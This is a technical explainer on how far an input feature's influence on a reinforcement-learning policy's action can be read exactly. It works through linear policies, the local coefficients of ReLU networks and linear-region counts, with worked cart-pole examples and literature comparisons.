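# Interpretability of dense neural reinforcement learning policies compared with piecewise-linear policies

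## What does it mean to read an input's influence on an action?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as the software controlling a simulated robot, by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes a state, which is a list of numbers such as joint angles and speeds, and responds with an action, such as a torque for each motor. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a single number that scores the step. The total reward over an episode is the return, and training adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase it. The function that maps states to actions is the policy, and each number in its input is a feature.

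Research on interpretable policies examines what a person can find out about why a policy chose an action. The narrowest and most concrete question is how much each input feature influenced a single decision. The answer depends heavily on the policy's form. Most policies for simulated robots are dense neural networks, in which every unit of a layer feeds every unit of the next. Even a small one, with two hidden layers of 256 units, has 65,536 weights between those layers, and none of them corresponds to a single feature such as a knee angle or a speed. The alternative is to build the policy from a few linear rules that a person can list and inspect.

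Many training algorithms, including the widely used soft actor-critic (SAC), train two functions, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates the return that will follow if the agent takes a given action in a given state, and the algorithm uses that estimate to improve the actor. After training, only the actor is needed to choose actions. Wabartha and Pineau (2024), in *Piecewise Linear Parametrization of Policies*, conclude that the critic can be as large and opaque as the task requires, because only the actor has to be readable. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, borrow a distinction from Anders Søgaard between inference opacity (nobody can say why the model gives this output for this input) and training opacity (nobody can say how the data produced these parameters). Making the actor readable removes its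 inference opacity but leaves its training opacity in place.

### A linear policy, worked through

The model case of readability is a linear policy. It multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results, usually with a constant:

action = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

A robot with several motors has one such row of coefficients per motor.

Take a pole hinged to a cart, where the action is a sideways force on the cart and the aim is to keep the pole upright. Suppose the policy is

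force = 20 × angle + 3 × angular velocity,

with the angle in radians from the vertical. The pole leans by 0.1 and is swinging back at −0.5 radians per second. The angle adds 20 × 0.1 = 2, the velocity adds 3 × (−0.5) = −1.5, and the force is 0.5. So the lean accounts for a push of 2, and the swing back towards the vertical cancels three quarters of it. There is no estimation anywhere in this account. The explanation is the computation.

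The coefficient (20 for the angle) measures sensitivity, or how much the force changes per unit of the feature. The contribution (2 for the angle) is the coefficient times the feature's current value. Ranking features by coefficient can give a different order from ranking them by contribution. If the pole leans by only 0.05 and swings back as fast as before, the angle contributes 1 and the velocity −1.5, so the velocity now has the larger effect, although neither coefficient has changed.

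Coefficients also depend on units. If the angle is measured in degrees, the lean of 0.1 radians becomes about 5.7 and the coefficient changes from 20 to about 0.35, but the contribution is still 2. If the velocity stays in radians per second, ranking the features by coefficient would put the angle far ahead of the velocity when the angle is in radians and far behind it when the angle is in degrees.

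Feature scale also matters in training. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, give the example of one feature that ranges from 90 to 100 and another that ranges from −1 to 1. The same small change in a coefficient changes the action far more if it is the first feature's coefficient. They therefore subtract each feature's mean and divide by its standard deviation, and they could not train a linear policy for a simulated humanoid without doing so. A coefficient on a rescaled feature gives the effect of a change of one standard deviation in that feature, which makes coefficients comparable. But the standard deviations come from the states the robot visited in training, so the comparison depends on those states.

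### What a contribution leaves open

An input's contribution doesn't depend on its units, but it does depend on where its zero is set. If we measure the pole's angle from the horizontal, so that upright is about 1.571 radians, the same policy becomes 20 × angle + 3 × velocity − 31.4. In the same state, the angle now contributes 33.4 instead of 2, so it looks overwhelming even though the policy behaves exactly as before. The constant subtracts 31.4, and the force is still 0.5.

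A feature's contribution to an action depends on the baseline state chosen for comparison. Relative to a baseline x⁰, feature i contributes wᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ⁰), and these contributions sum to the difference between the action taken and the action the policy would take at the baseline. If the pole leans by 0.1 in both the current state and the baseline, for example, the angle contributes nothing.

Different methods use different baselines, often with little comment. Mania and colleagues normalise states so that the average state is zero. SHAP, a popular method for explaining trained models, divides up the difference between a prediction and the average prediction, as Hatherley and colleagues describe it. In *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty*, Xie, Karol and Hodgins (2026) train characters to imitate recorded motions and input the body's position and orientation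 as a displacement from the recorded pose. This last kind of baseline seems the most natural for balance and imitation tasks, since zero then means the body is where it should be. Other tasks may have no obvious baseline.

Correlated features also make contributions harder to interpret. Suppose the cart carries two sensors for the same angle. Coefficients of 20 and 0 produce the same forces as 10 and 10, or as 35 and −15. In the state above, the last pair gives one sensor a contribution of 3.5 and the other −1.5. All three policies earn the same return, so the reward does not favor any of them during training, and all three sets of contributions are exact. The policies would behave differently if one sensor broke, so the contributions describe a real difference. But they don't show how much the angle matters to balancing unless the reader knows to add the two together. Legged robots have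 many milder cases of this problem, since the hip and knee move together through each stride.

Lipton (2016) notes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that a linear model may link flu vaccination to higher or lower flu risk depending on whether its inputs also include old age, infancy or immune deficiency. Likewise, a policy's coefficient describes what that policy computes from its particular inputs, and retraining the policy with one more sensor could reverse the coefficient's sign.

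An input's influence on the action also differs from its influence on the return. The force on the cart changes the next state, which changes the next force, and the return adds up rewards over perhaps a thousand such steps. In a task that rewards only forward speed, a wrist angle might largely determine the torque at the wrist but have little effect on the return. Wabartha and Pineau list the causal influence of each feature on task success among the properties an interpretable policy should ideally have, but they concede that their own readable policies lack it.

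### One decision, or the whole policy

Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sorts more than 250 papers by what they try to explain: a single action, a sequence of interactions, or the whole policy. This distinction matters for every policy except a linear one, where it nearly disappears because the same coefficients apply in every state. *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies* (2026), a case study of a simulated runner, argues that input-output relationships at a single time step are not enough to explain locomotion. That seems right for explaining how the robot runs, since a gait is a cycle and a single time step can't show one. But explaining why the knee motor applied a particular torque at a given moment is still a single-step problem.

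Lipton's strict test for understanding a whole policy is simulatability, which requires that a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that produces the output. Decomposability is a weaker property, which requires that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Ten years later, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses these terms to classify models.

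The pole policy passes both tests with two multiplications and a sum. But a linear policy isn't always simulatable, and Lipton warns that a linear model with enough inputs can be less transparent than a compact neural network. The humanoid that Xie and colleagues control has 28 joints. An angle and a speed for each joint make 56 features, not counting the motion of the whole body, so a linear rule for all the joints has at least 28 × 56 = 1,568 coefficients. A reader can look up any single contribution exactly, but nobody will hold the whole policy in mind. The full matrices are partly redundant. For walking, matrices of rank 14 performed as well, and matrices of rank 2 still produced a walk, though a worse one. Lowering the rank doesn't obviously make the policy easier to understand, however, since each remaining direction combines many joints. Experiments with human subjects are needed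 to find out how well people manage such calculations in practice.

Decomposability is also why this research mostly uses physical measurements rather than camera images. A linear policy over pixels would have exact contributions, such as 0.003 from the pixel in row 40, column 112. But that pixel may show the pole in one frame and the wall behind it in the next, so the number means nothing to a person. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish tabular data, where each feature is meaningful by itself, from raw data such as images and sound, where it isn't. Wabartha and Pineau choose robots whose inputs are physical variables for this reason, so their findings provide little evidence about robots that act from video. Lipton points out that linear models often match neural networks only after heavy feature engineering, which can make the inputs as hard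 to interpret as the network was.

### Explain afterwards, or train something readable

A policy's decisions can be explained in three ways. Post-hoc methods explain a dense policy's decisions after training, without changing the policy. Distillation trains a simpler policy, often a decision tree, to imitate the dense one. Direct training restricts the policy's form from the start, so the policy that learns the task is itself readable. Among papers on interpretable policies, Saulières counts 34 that use distillation and 54 that use direct training. Only four of those 54 write the policy as an equation; hierarchical policies, rules and decision trees are all more common.

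Distillation trains a new policy to imitate the original. Reading the new policy gives the true reasons for the robot's actions if it replaces the original as the robot's controller. If the original stays in control, the new policy explains those actions only approximately.

The best-known case against such commentary is Rudin (2018), *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, which argues that explanations "must be wrong." An explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model, and nobody would need the original. A simpler explanation must therefore differ from the model somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is false, and the user can't tell which.

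Rudin adds that two models can give identical outputs for different reasons. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race contributed to its predictions, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But race correlates with age and criminal history, and the score may use only those. The problem is the same as with the two angle sensors, but worse, because a model fitted to the outputs can't separate features that move together, whereas one can look up which sensor a linear policy uses.

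Rudin also denies that readable models are usually less accurate: a three-rule model based on age and past crimes predicts reoffending as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. It is unclear how far this applies to robots, because the evidence comes mostly from prediction on tabular data, and Rudin and colleagues list interpretable reinforcement learning among ten open challenges.

The main reply is that post-hoc explanations can still be useful even though they are approximate. Hatherley and colleagues point out that people rely on human experts' explanations, which often fail to match how the experts reached their judgements. They cite an experiment in which radiologists working with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when the system also highlighted the relevant parts of the image, and another in which explanations helped users predict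 how a model's output would change with its input. They also report studies with contrary results, including one where explanations made the human-AI team perform worse. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues from the practice of science, where deliberately simplified models produce real understanding so long as people know their limits and test them. But it also cites a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that popular attribution methods, including SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a neural network behaves.

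The reply doesn't help much with the question of how much one feature influenced one action. Answering that question requires a correct measurement of something inside the model, and a highlighted image can make a team of doctors more accurate without providing one. Rudin's argument also has a gap, because it concerns explanations meant to stand in for a model across all its inputs. It doesn't rule out an account of a single decision that is exact for that decision and makes no claim about the others.

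### How far purely linear policies got

If one linear function could control every robot, the question of how to read an input's influence would be mostly settled. For a while, this seemed less far-fetched than it sounds. In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017) trained linear policies on six simulated robots from the standard OpenAI Gym benchmark and compared them with published scores for dense networks trained with the TRPO algorithm. A year later, Mania and colleagues trained linear policies with an even simpler method. They nudged all the coefficients in a random direction, ran the robot with the nudge added and then with it subtracted, and moved the coefficients towards whichever version earned more reward.

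| Simulated robot | Linear policy, 2017 | Dense network (TRPO), 2017 | Linear policy, best result, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 366 | 131 | 365 |
| Hopper | 3,651 | 3,668 | 3,909 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,149 | 4,800 | 6,722 |
| Walker | 5,234 | 5,594 | 11,389 |
| Ant | 4,607 | 5,007 | 5,146 |
| Humanoid | 6,440 | 6,482 | 11,600 |

These returns somewhat overstate how well the linear policies perform. The last column reports the best result across all the training settings tried and three random seeds. Across a hundred seeds, the random search succeeded about 70% of the time on most of the robots and only 20% of the time on the walker. The benchmark also awards the humanoid 5 points for every step on which it has not fallen. Standing still for a thousand steps earns nearly 5,000 points, so the near-tie in the 2017 columns means less than it seems to. Some of the humanoids that Mania and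 colleagues trained moved by hopping on one leg or walking backwards.

SAC is a stronger baseline than TRPO. With equal amounts of simulated experience, the linear policies in Mania and colleagues' comparison beat SAC on the hopper (3,306 against about 3,000) and the walker (4,205 against about 3,500), and fell somewhat behind on the ant. On HalfCheetah they reached 5,024 against about 11,500. HalfCheetah gives no bonus for staying upright, so this is the clearest evidence in the set that a single linear rule can score far below a neural policy.

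Control theory partly explains why a linear policy can control a legged robot. When a system's dynamics are linear and its cost is quadratic, the best possible policy is a linear function of the state. Legged robots are not linear systems, but one that stays close to a steady gait visits only a narrow range of states, where a linear policy may be good enough. The benchmarks encourage policies that stay in this range because, as Rajeswaran and colleagues observe, episodes start near a good posture and mostly end when the robot falls. When a push took their walker outside its usual states, it fell and could not get up. They blame the training conditions for this rather than the linear form. When they started some episodes with the walker lying on the ground, a linear policy learned to get up and move forward, but its gait was less efficient than a dense network's. A policy that applied linear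 weights to 500 sine waves performed best, but the input to each wave is a random mixture of every measurement, so that policy loses the meaningful inputs that made linear policies readable.

In the most recent result, Xie and colleagues keep the linear rule but let it change over time. A small network takes the recorded motion as its input and produces a new table of coefficients for each moment, which is then applied to the character's actual state. These policies matched or beat dense networks on walking, a backflip and table-tennis footwork, and the method also controlled a real four-legged robot, Spot. For Spot's pacing gait, the tables change 15 times a second over a 0.6-second cycle, or nine tables per cycle. The timing of the changes comes from the recorded motion, so without a recording to imitate, something else has to determine when the coefficients should change.

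In harder tasks, an input's influence has to depend on the state. Suppose the pole starts hanging below the cart. To swing it up, the policy has to push in time with the pole's motion and build up energy, and the direction of the lean hardly matters. Near the top, the lean matters most. The angle therefore needs a coefficient near zero at the bottom and a large one at the top, but a linear policy has only one coefficient for it. When Wabartha and Pineau trained a policy with several linear rules on this task, some of the rules swung the pole up and others held it steady. Such a policy is piecewise linear, meaning it applies one linear function in one set of states and another elsewhere. A dense network is also piecewise linear if its units use the common ReLU activation, which passes positive values and sets negative ones to zero. The two kinds of policy differ in how many pieces they have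 and whether anyone can list them.

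## Can that influence be computed exactly in a dense network?

In a dense network of ReLU units, we can compute that influence exactly for one decision at a time. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, its bias. ReLU then either keeps the result (the unit is on) or replaces it with zero (the unit is off). Once we know which units are on, the remaining steps only multiply by fixed weights and add, so the network reduces to one linear function plus a constant.

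The activation pattern is the list of which units are on and which are off. States that share a pattern form a linear region, and the policy applies the same coefficients to all of them. Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022) describe control policies this way in *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They note that "affine" is more precise, because of the constant, but that most people say "linear" for convenience.

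### The formula for the local coefficients

Take a policy with two hidden layers. Call its weight matrices W₁, W₂ and W₃ and its biases b₁, b₂ and b₃. For the current state x, let D₁ be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit of the first hidden layer that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off, and let D₂ be the same for the second hidden layer. At this state, multiplying by D₁ or D₂ has the same effect as applying ReLU, so

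action = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃.

Multiplying out the brackets gives

action = Vx + c, where V = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁ and c = W₃D₂W₂D₁b₁ + W₃D₂b₂ + b₃.

V holds the local coefficients, with one row per motor and one column per feature. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2018) gives the same formula for any number of layers and notes that computing V adds only a little to the computation needed to run the network. The size of V doesn't depend on the hidden layers, so a policy with 17 features and 6 motors has 102 local coefficients whether its hidden layers have 8 units or 8,000. A linear policy with the same features and motors would need just as many coefficients to account for a single decision.

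Each entry of V is a sum over paths from the feature to the motor. Each path passes through one unit in each hidden layer and contributes the product of the weights along it, but only if all of those units are on. With two hidden layers of 256 units each, up to 65,536 paths contribute to one entry. *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) derives linear models from various types of path through the network.

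Standard training software already computes gradients, so there is no need to multiply these matrices out. The gradient of an action with respect to the state is the rate at which the action changes per unit of each feature. By the chain rule, it is the product of the layers' weights and the slopes of the activation functions. The slope of ReLU is 1 for a unit that is on and 0 for a unit that is off, and these slopes are the entries of D₁ and D₂. One backward pass therefore returns one row of V, so a robot with six motors needs six passes. Subtracting Vx from the action leaves the constant. *Explainable Bayesian deep learning through input-skip Latent Binary Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) obtains its local explanations this way and extends the result to every continuous piecewise-linear activation function.

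Wabartha and Pineau count the backward pass as a disadvantage of dense networks, because the policy they propose outputs its coefficients as it chooses an action. The disadvantage is fairly small. If obtaining the coefficients were the only difficulty with dense policies, the backward pass would solve it.

### A network with two units

Return to the pole on its cart, with θ for the lean and ω for the angular velocity, and let the policy be a network with one hidden layer of two units:

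h₁ = max(0, 2θ + ω)

h₂ = max(0, −θ + ω − 0.1)

action = 3h₁ − 2h₂

Suppose θ = 0.2 and ω = 0.1. The sum inside h₁ is 0.5, so h₁ is on. The sum inside h₂ is −0.2, so h₂ is off. The action is 3 × (2θ + ω) = 6θ + 3ω, which comes to 1.5. The lean contributes 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 and the velocity contributes 3 × 0.1 = 0.3.

Now suppose θ = 0.1 and ω = 0.3. The sums are 0.5 and 0.1, so both units are on. The lean affects the action through two paths, whose weights multiply to 2 × 3 = 6 and −1 × −2 = 2, so its coefficient is 8. The products for the velocity's paths are 3 and −2, so its coefficient is 1. The bias of −0.1 in h₂ adds a constant of −0.1 × −2 = 0.2. The action is 8 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.3.

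A network this small can be written out completely, since two units have only four activation patterns.

| Units that are on | Coefficient of θ | Coefficient of ω | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| h₁ only | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| h₂ only | 2 | −2 | 0.2 |
| Both | 8 | 1 | 0.2 |

Each row is the function that the policy computes in its region, exact up to rounding error, rather than an approximation fitted to samples of the policy's behaviour. Rudin's objection to approximate explanations therefore doesn't apply.

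But a single row doesn't cover states outside its region, which makes contributions harder to interpret than they were for a linear policy, where they always summed to the difference between the action taken and the action at the baseline. At θ = 0.1 and ω = 0.3, the contributions are 0.8 and 0.3, which sum to 1.1. But if the baseline is an upright, motionless pole, the network's output there is 0, and the difference in actions is 1.3. The missing 0.2 is the constant, which appears because h₂ is on in the current state and off at the baseline. The values of θ and ω switched h₂ on, but the local coefficients don't attribute the 0.2 to either. The contributions still sum to the full difference if the baseline lies in the same region as the current state. Otherwise, dividing up the remainder requires a further assumption, and methods such as integrated gradients and Shapley values use different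 ones.

Contributions can also jump when the action doesn't. At θ = 0.1 and ω = 0.2, the sum inside h₂ is exactly zero, so the state sits on the boundary between two regions. Both rows of the table give an action of 1.2 there. In one region, the lean and the velocity contribute 0.6 each. In the other, the lean contributes 0.8, the velocity 0.2, and the constant 0.2. Two states on opposite sides of the boundary could differ by a millionth of a radian and produce almost identical forces, but have quite different explanations, both of them exact. A tiny difference in the sensor reading could therefore determine whether an engineer finds that the velocity contributed as much as the lean or a quarter as much.

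The coefficients are ambiguous exactly on a boundary. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019) allows the slope of a unit whose sum is zero to be either 0 or 1, provided that the choice is consistent across the network. This rarely matters, because boundaries take up no volume and a measured state almost never lands on one. However, a designer may choose a state that lies on one. In the two-unit network, the most natural baseline is the upright, motionless pole, which makes the sum inside h₁ zero, so the coefficients there are either (0, 0) or (6, 3), depending on the convention.

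### How far the coefficients hold

The distance from the current state to the edge of its region can be computed exactly too. Each unit switches where its sum equals zero, and within the current region each unit's sum is a linear function of the features, even for units deep in the network. The region is therefore the set of states that satisfy one linear inequality per unit, which makes it a convex shape with flat sides. Lee and colleagues and Croce and colleagues both derive the distance to the nearest side:

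distance = the smallest value, over all hidden units, of |z| / ‖∇z‖,

where z is the unit's sum and ‖∇z‖ is the length of its gradient with respect to the features.

At θ = 0.2 and ω = 0.1, the sum inside h₁ is 0.5 and its gradient is (2, 1), with length 2.24, so its boundary is 0.22 away. The sum inside h₂ is −0.2 and its gradient is (−1, 1), with length 1.41, so its boundary is 0.14 away. The coefficients (6, 3) are therefore valid for every state within 0.14 of the current one. The nearest state where they stop being valid is θ = 0.1, ω = 0.2.

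This distance adds radians to radians per second, so it depends on the units, as the coefficients do. Measuring it on normalised features is more meaningful. Croce and colleagues also prove the formula for other distance measures, one of which may be easier to use. With it, dividing |z| by the sum of the absolute values in the gradient gives the amount by which every feature can change at once. In this state, that amount is 0.2 / 2 = 0.1, so θ and ω can each move by up to 0.1 in any combination without changing the coefficients.

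A policy with 512 hidden units needs 512 of these gradients, which would be slow to compute one by one. Because the network is linear within a region, Lee and colleagues instead hold the activation pattern fixed, run a batch of modified inputs forward through the network, and recover every unit's gradient from the results. The batch size is proportional to the number of features. They also point out that the distance is a lower bound. Crossing a boundary changes the activation pattern, but neighbouring regions sometimes have the same coefficients, for example when the unit that switches feeds only into units that are off.

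The formula gives the distance to the edge of a region but not the coefficients beyond it. Those directly across a boundary are easy to compute because only one unit switches. The coefficients change by that unit's gradient multiplied by its effect on the action. When h₂ turns on, they change by −2 × (−1, 1) = (2, −2), which takes (6, 3) to (8, 1). But a region in a large network can have hundreds of neighbours, each with neighbours of its own. Larger changes of state cross several boundaries, and the local coefficients can then give badly wrong predictions. If the pole in the first example swings at 0.6 instead of 0.1, the row for h₁ predicts an action of 3.0, but the network outputs 2.4.

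### Methods that list the regions

*Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) introduced OpenBox, the first method to use this structure for exact interpretation. OpenBox runs every training example through a network and records each new activation pattern. For each pattern, it stores the inequalities that explain why an input falls in that region and the coefficients that explain the output there. In one test, a network with 22 hidden units used 266 patterns on 20,000 training points, out of about 4.2 million conceivable patterns. On photographs of clothing, the stored linear functions reproduced the network's output for every image in the test sample. LIME, a popular method that fits an approximate linear model around each input, gave outputs visibly different from the network's, including some probabilities outside the range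 from 0 to 1.

The same experiments show that exact coefficients may still be hard to understand. For a network that distinguished coats from pullovers, Chu and colleagues describe the coefficients as cluttered. When they retrained the network with constraints that kept weights non-negative and mostly zero, the coefficients highlighted the collar and shoulders, and accuracy on new images barely changed (86.7% against 86.8%).

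*Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea with RENTT, a method that converts a network into a decision tree. Each split in the tree tests whether one unit's sum is positive, and each leaf holds the linear function for the resulting pattern. RENTT builds only the branches that the training data use, and the tree matches the network to machine precision. On small tabular datasets, its running time grew with roughly the 1.3rd to 1.5th power of the number of hidden units, compared with about the 19th power for an earlier exact conversion. Memory limits the method more than running time does. Monke and colleagues estimate that a network with 10,000 hidden units would need between 31 and 630 gigabytes.

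Monke and colleagues report both the coefficient and the contribution of each feature. To check the method, they trained a small network to compute the absolute value of a number, and RENTT returned the correct coefficients, −1 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. Each question in the tree uses a weighted sum of all the features, and they concede that such trees may be too complex to understand. They therefore don't present the tree itself as a readable explanation, but summarise it by averaging contributions over a region or a dataset. An average over many regions no longer gives the function that the network applies in any one of them.

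*AffineLens* (Wei, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method of the same name that does not depend on training data. The user sets limits on each feature, and the method finds every region within those limits by solving a series of linear programs (optimisation problems with linear constraints) and moving from each region to its neighbours. For a robot, this would include regions that the policy has never visited, such as those it might enter after a hard push. In principle, then, someone could write out a dense policy as a table like the one for the two-unit network, but for realistic networks the table would be far too long for a person to read.

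### Where the reading stops being exact

The derivation only works if every step between the features and the action is linear or piecewise linear. Convolutions, residual connections and max pooling qualify, as do ReLU variants such as leaky ReLU, which lets through a fraction of each negative value. Smooth activation functions such as tanh don't qualify, because no single set of coefficients holds across a region. A tanh network's gradient is the correct rate of change in each state, but it generally differs in the next state, however close. Monke and colleagues can approximate a smooth function with short straight pieces, but they warn that the number of regions then grows too large for the conversion to be feasible.

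Even a policy with ReLU units throughout usually ends in a smooth step, because motors accept commands only within a permitted range. Wabartha and Pineau train SAC policies that apply tanh to the output to keep every action between −1 and 1. They read the policy's coefficients before this step, as statisticians read those of a logistic regression before the score is converted into a probability. The coefficients are therefore exact for the output before tanh, but not for the resulting torque.

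If the two-unit network ended in tanh, its score of 1.5 would become an action of 0.905. The slope of tanh at that point is 0.18, so a small change in the lean would change the action at a rate of about 1.1 per radian, not 6. Tanh shrinks all the coefficients for one motor's decision by the same factor, so the features keep their ranking. That factor can differ between motors and between moments, so the original coefficients can't be compared across them. For a motor with a score of 4, the action is 0.9993 and the slope is about 0.001, so even a feature with a large coefficient has almost no effect. Comparing two motors therefore requires multiplying each one's coefficients by its slope first. Hard clipping to the range from −1 to 1 would avoid the approximation because it is piecewise linear, leaving the coefficients unchanged inside the limits and making them zero outside.

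Wabartha and Pineau's compact piecewise-linear policies end in the same tanh, so the squashing step affects them just as much. The randomness that SAC adds to actions during training also affects them just as much. In evaluation, their policies use the mean action without noise, and the coefficients describe that mean.

Memory causes a different problem, because a recurrent network feeds part of its output at one time step back in as input at the next. With ReLU units, its action is still piecewise linear in the current features and the stored values together, but the stored values are not measurements like joint angles. To trace their influence back to measurements, one must write out the network for all the earlier time steps, as Monke and colleagues do. A policy with 17 features that has been running for 100 steps then has 1,700 exact coefficients per motor, which is too many to read easily.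 The depth of the corresponding decision tree also grows in proportion to the number of time steps. Common recurrent designs such as the LSTM use smooth functions inside, so the calculation isn't exact for them.

### Layer normalization

Wabartha and Pineau list layer normalization among the linear layers and write that a ReLU network that includes it remains piecewise linear. This is a mistake. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation. Subtracting the mean is linear, but the standard deviation depends on the input, and dividing one function of the input by another doesn't generally give a piecewise-linear function.

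*SKI to go Faster* (2023) makes the same error in a proof. The proof is that layer normalization applies the same affine transformation to each unit in a layer, and affine transformations preserve piecewise linearity. The transformation is the same for every unit, but it changes with the input, and the proof is valid only if the transformation is fixed.

Ni, Guo and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization* that layer normalization is nonlinear, and show that a network with only linear layers and layer normalization can separate classes that no linear function can. This result alone doesn't rule out piecewise linearity, since ReLU is both nonlinear and piecewise linear. But Ni and colleagues also describe the division in layer normalization as moving every set of values onto a sphere. Layer normalization can therefore turn a straight line into an arc, which no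 piecewise-linear function can do because it turns a straight line into a chain of straight segments.

For example, suppose three units have the values t + 1, t − 1 and −2t, where t is a feature. Their mean is zero and their standard deviation is √((2 + 6t²)/3). After normalization, the third unit's value is 0 when t = 0, −1.22 when t = 1 and −1.36 when t = 2. The curve through these points has no straight segment, so no fixed coefficient is exact over any range of t, however small.

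Treating the standard deviation as a constant still gives a result that looks exact. At t = 1 the standard deviation is 1.63, so the third unit's coefficient is −2 / 1.63 = −1.22, and multiplying this by t reproduces the unit's value. But the true rate of change at t = 1 is −0.31, a quarter as large, because raising t also raises the standard deviation. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) applies a similar method to Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. It blocks certain gradients so that the quantities involved are treated as constants, and the resulting matrix reproduces each model's output to about one part in a million. The ordinary gradient matrix doesn't reproduce it. In a ReLU network, the same coefficients both add up to the output (with the constant) and predict how it responds to small changes, but with layer normalization these two uses require different coefficients.

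Batch normalization causes no such difficulty after training. Its mean and standard deviation are then frozen, so it reduces to a fixed affine step, as Wei and colleagues note. The same is true of normalizing a policy's features with statistics collected during training.

The mistake doesn't undermine Wabartha and Pineau's experiments, since the settings they list for their own policies include no layer normalization. But it could lead a reader who trains a dense policy with layer normalization to wrongly treat its gradients as exact local coefficients. Wabartha and Pineau's compact piecewise-linear policies could safely use layer normalization inside the gate, because the gate only selects a linear sub-policy, which then multiplies the original features.

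## How long does one decision's explanation stay valid?

A dense policy's local coefficients are exact until the state crosses into another linear region. How soon that happens depends on how closely spaced the boundaries are along the robot's path and how far the state moves in one step.

### How many regions a network has

A network with N hidden units has at most 2^N activation patterns, and therefore at most 2^N linear regions. For two layers of 256 units, this limit has 155 digits. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, explain how depth can produce very many regions. A layer can fold its input, as the absolute value function folds the number line at zero and puts −3 and 3 in the same place. Any bend that a later layer adds to the folded line appears in both halves of the original. Each further layer can fold again, so the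 maximum number of regions grows exponentially with the number of layers but only polynomially with their width.

Networks that come close to the maximum number of linear regions are fragile. Hanin and Rolnick's *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) describes a construction by Matus Telgarsky in which 34 units produce a sawtooth with 1,024 teeth. When Hanin and Rolnick add a little random noise to its weights and biases, most of the linear regions disappear. At the other extreme, a network whose weights are all zero has a single region.

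Hanin and Rolnick studied networks with random initial weights to find out where ordinary networks fall in this range. They proved that the average number of regions along a line through the input space is proportional to the number of units, regardless of depth. Intuitively, a typical unit's sum rises and falls only a few times along a line, so it crosses zero and adds a boundary only a few times. Depth would multiply the count only if the sums swung widely or the weights were carefully coordinated, and training rarely seems to produce either. In networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, the count started at about one region per unit, dipped early in training, then recovered, and it stayed close to that level throughout.

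The gap between possible and typical region counts is large even along a single line. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *Expressivity Saturation* that a line can cross at most (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)… regions, where n₁, n₂ and so on are the layer widths. For two layers of 1,024 units, that allows just over a million regions, whereas one region per unit gives about 2,000.

Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, estimate that a network with N units and n features has, on average, at most about Nⁿ/n! regions across the whole input space, again regardless of depth. For 512 units and 17 features, this comes to about 3 × 10³¹, which is a tiny fraction of 2^512 but still far too many for anyone to read.

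Exact counts support the claim about depth. Wei and colleagues used AffineLens to count every region of some small trained classifiers within a box where each feature runs from −1 to 1. Three of their designs have 64 hidden units in total, arranged in different numbers of layers:

| Arrangement of 64 hidden units | Regions with 3 features | Regions with 4 features |
|---|---|---|
| One layer of 64 | 15,800 | 188,312 |
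| Two layers of 32 | 12,442 | 256,653 |
| Four layers of 16 | 10,524 | 163,502 |

Going from one layer to four changes the number of regions by less than a factor of two, whereas adding a fourth feature multiplies it by 12 to 21. Wei and colleagues conclude that depth greatly increases the number of regions, but they compare networks with the same width per layer, so their deeper networks also have more units. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) notes that shallow networks had slightly more regions than deep ones in some of Hanin and Rolnick's experiments, which fits the three-feature column but not the four-feature one.

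### Listing every region

For most robots, the regions can't all be listed, because their number grows so quickly with the number of features. For one layer of 64 units, Wei and colleagues found 742 regions with two features and 2,149,855 with five. By a classical formula, which Montúfar and colleagues apply to networks with one hidden layer, the maximum for five features is about 8.3 million, so the trained network had about a quarter of that maximum inside the box alone. HalfCheetah, the simulated runner, has 17 features, for which the same formula gives a maximum of about 2 × 10¹⁵ regions with 64 units. Policies usually have many more units than that.

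Exact counts of linear regions with hundreds of inputs exist only for tiny networks, such as the digit classifiers with 22 hidden units in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017). Faster computers probably won't change this much. Qi and colleagues cite a proof that exact counting is NP-hard and #P-hard even for shallow networks, so no known method keeps the running time manageable as networks grow.

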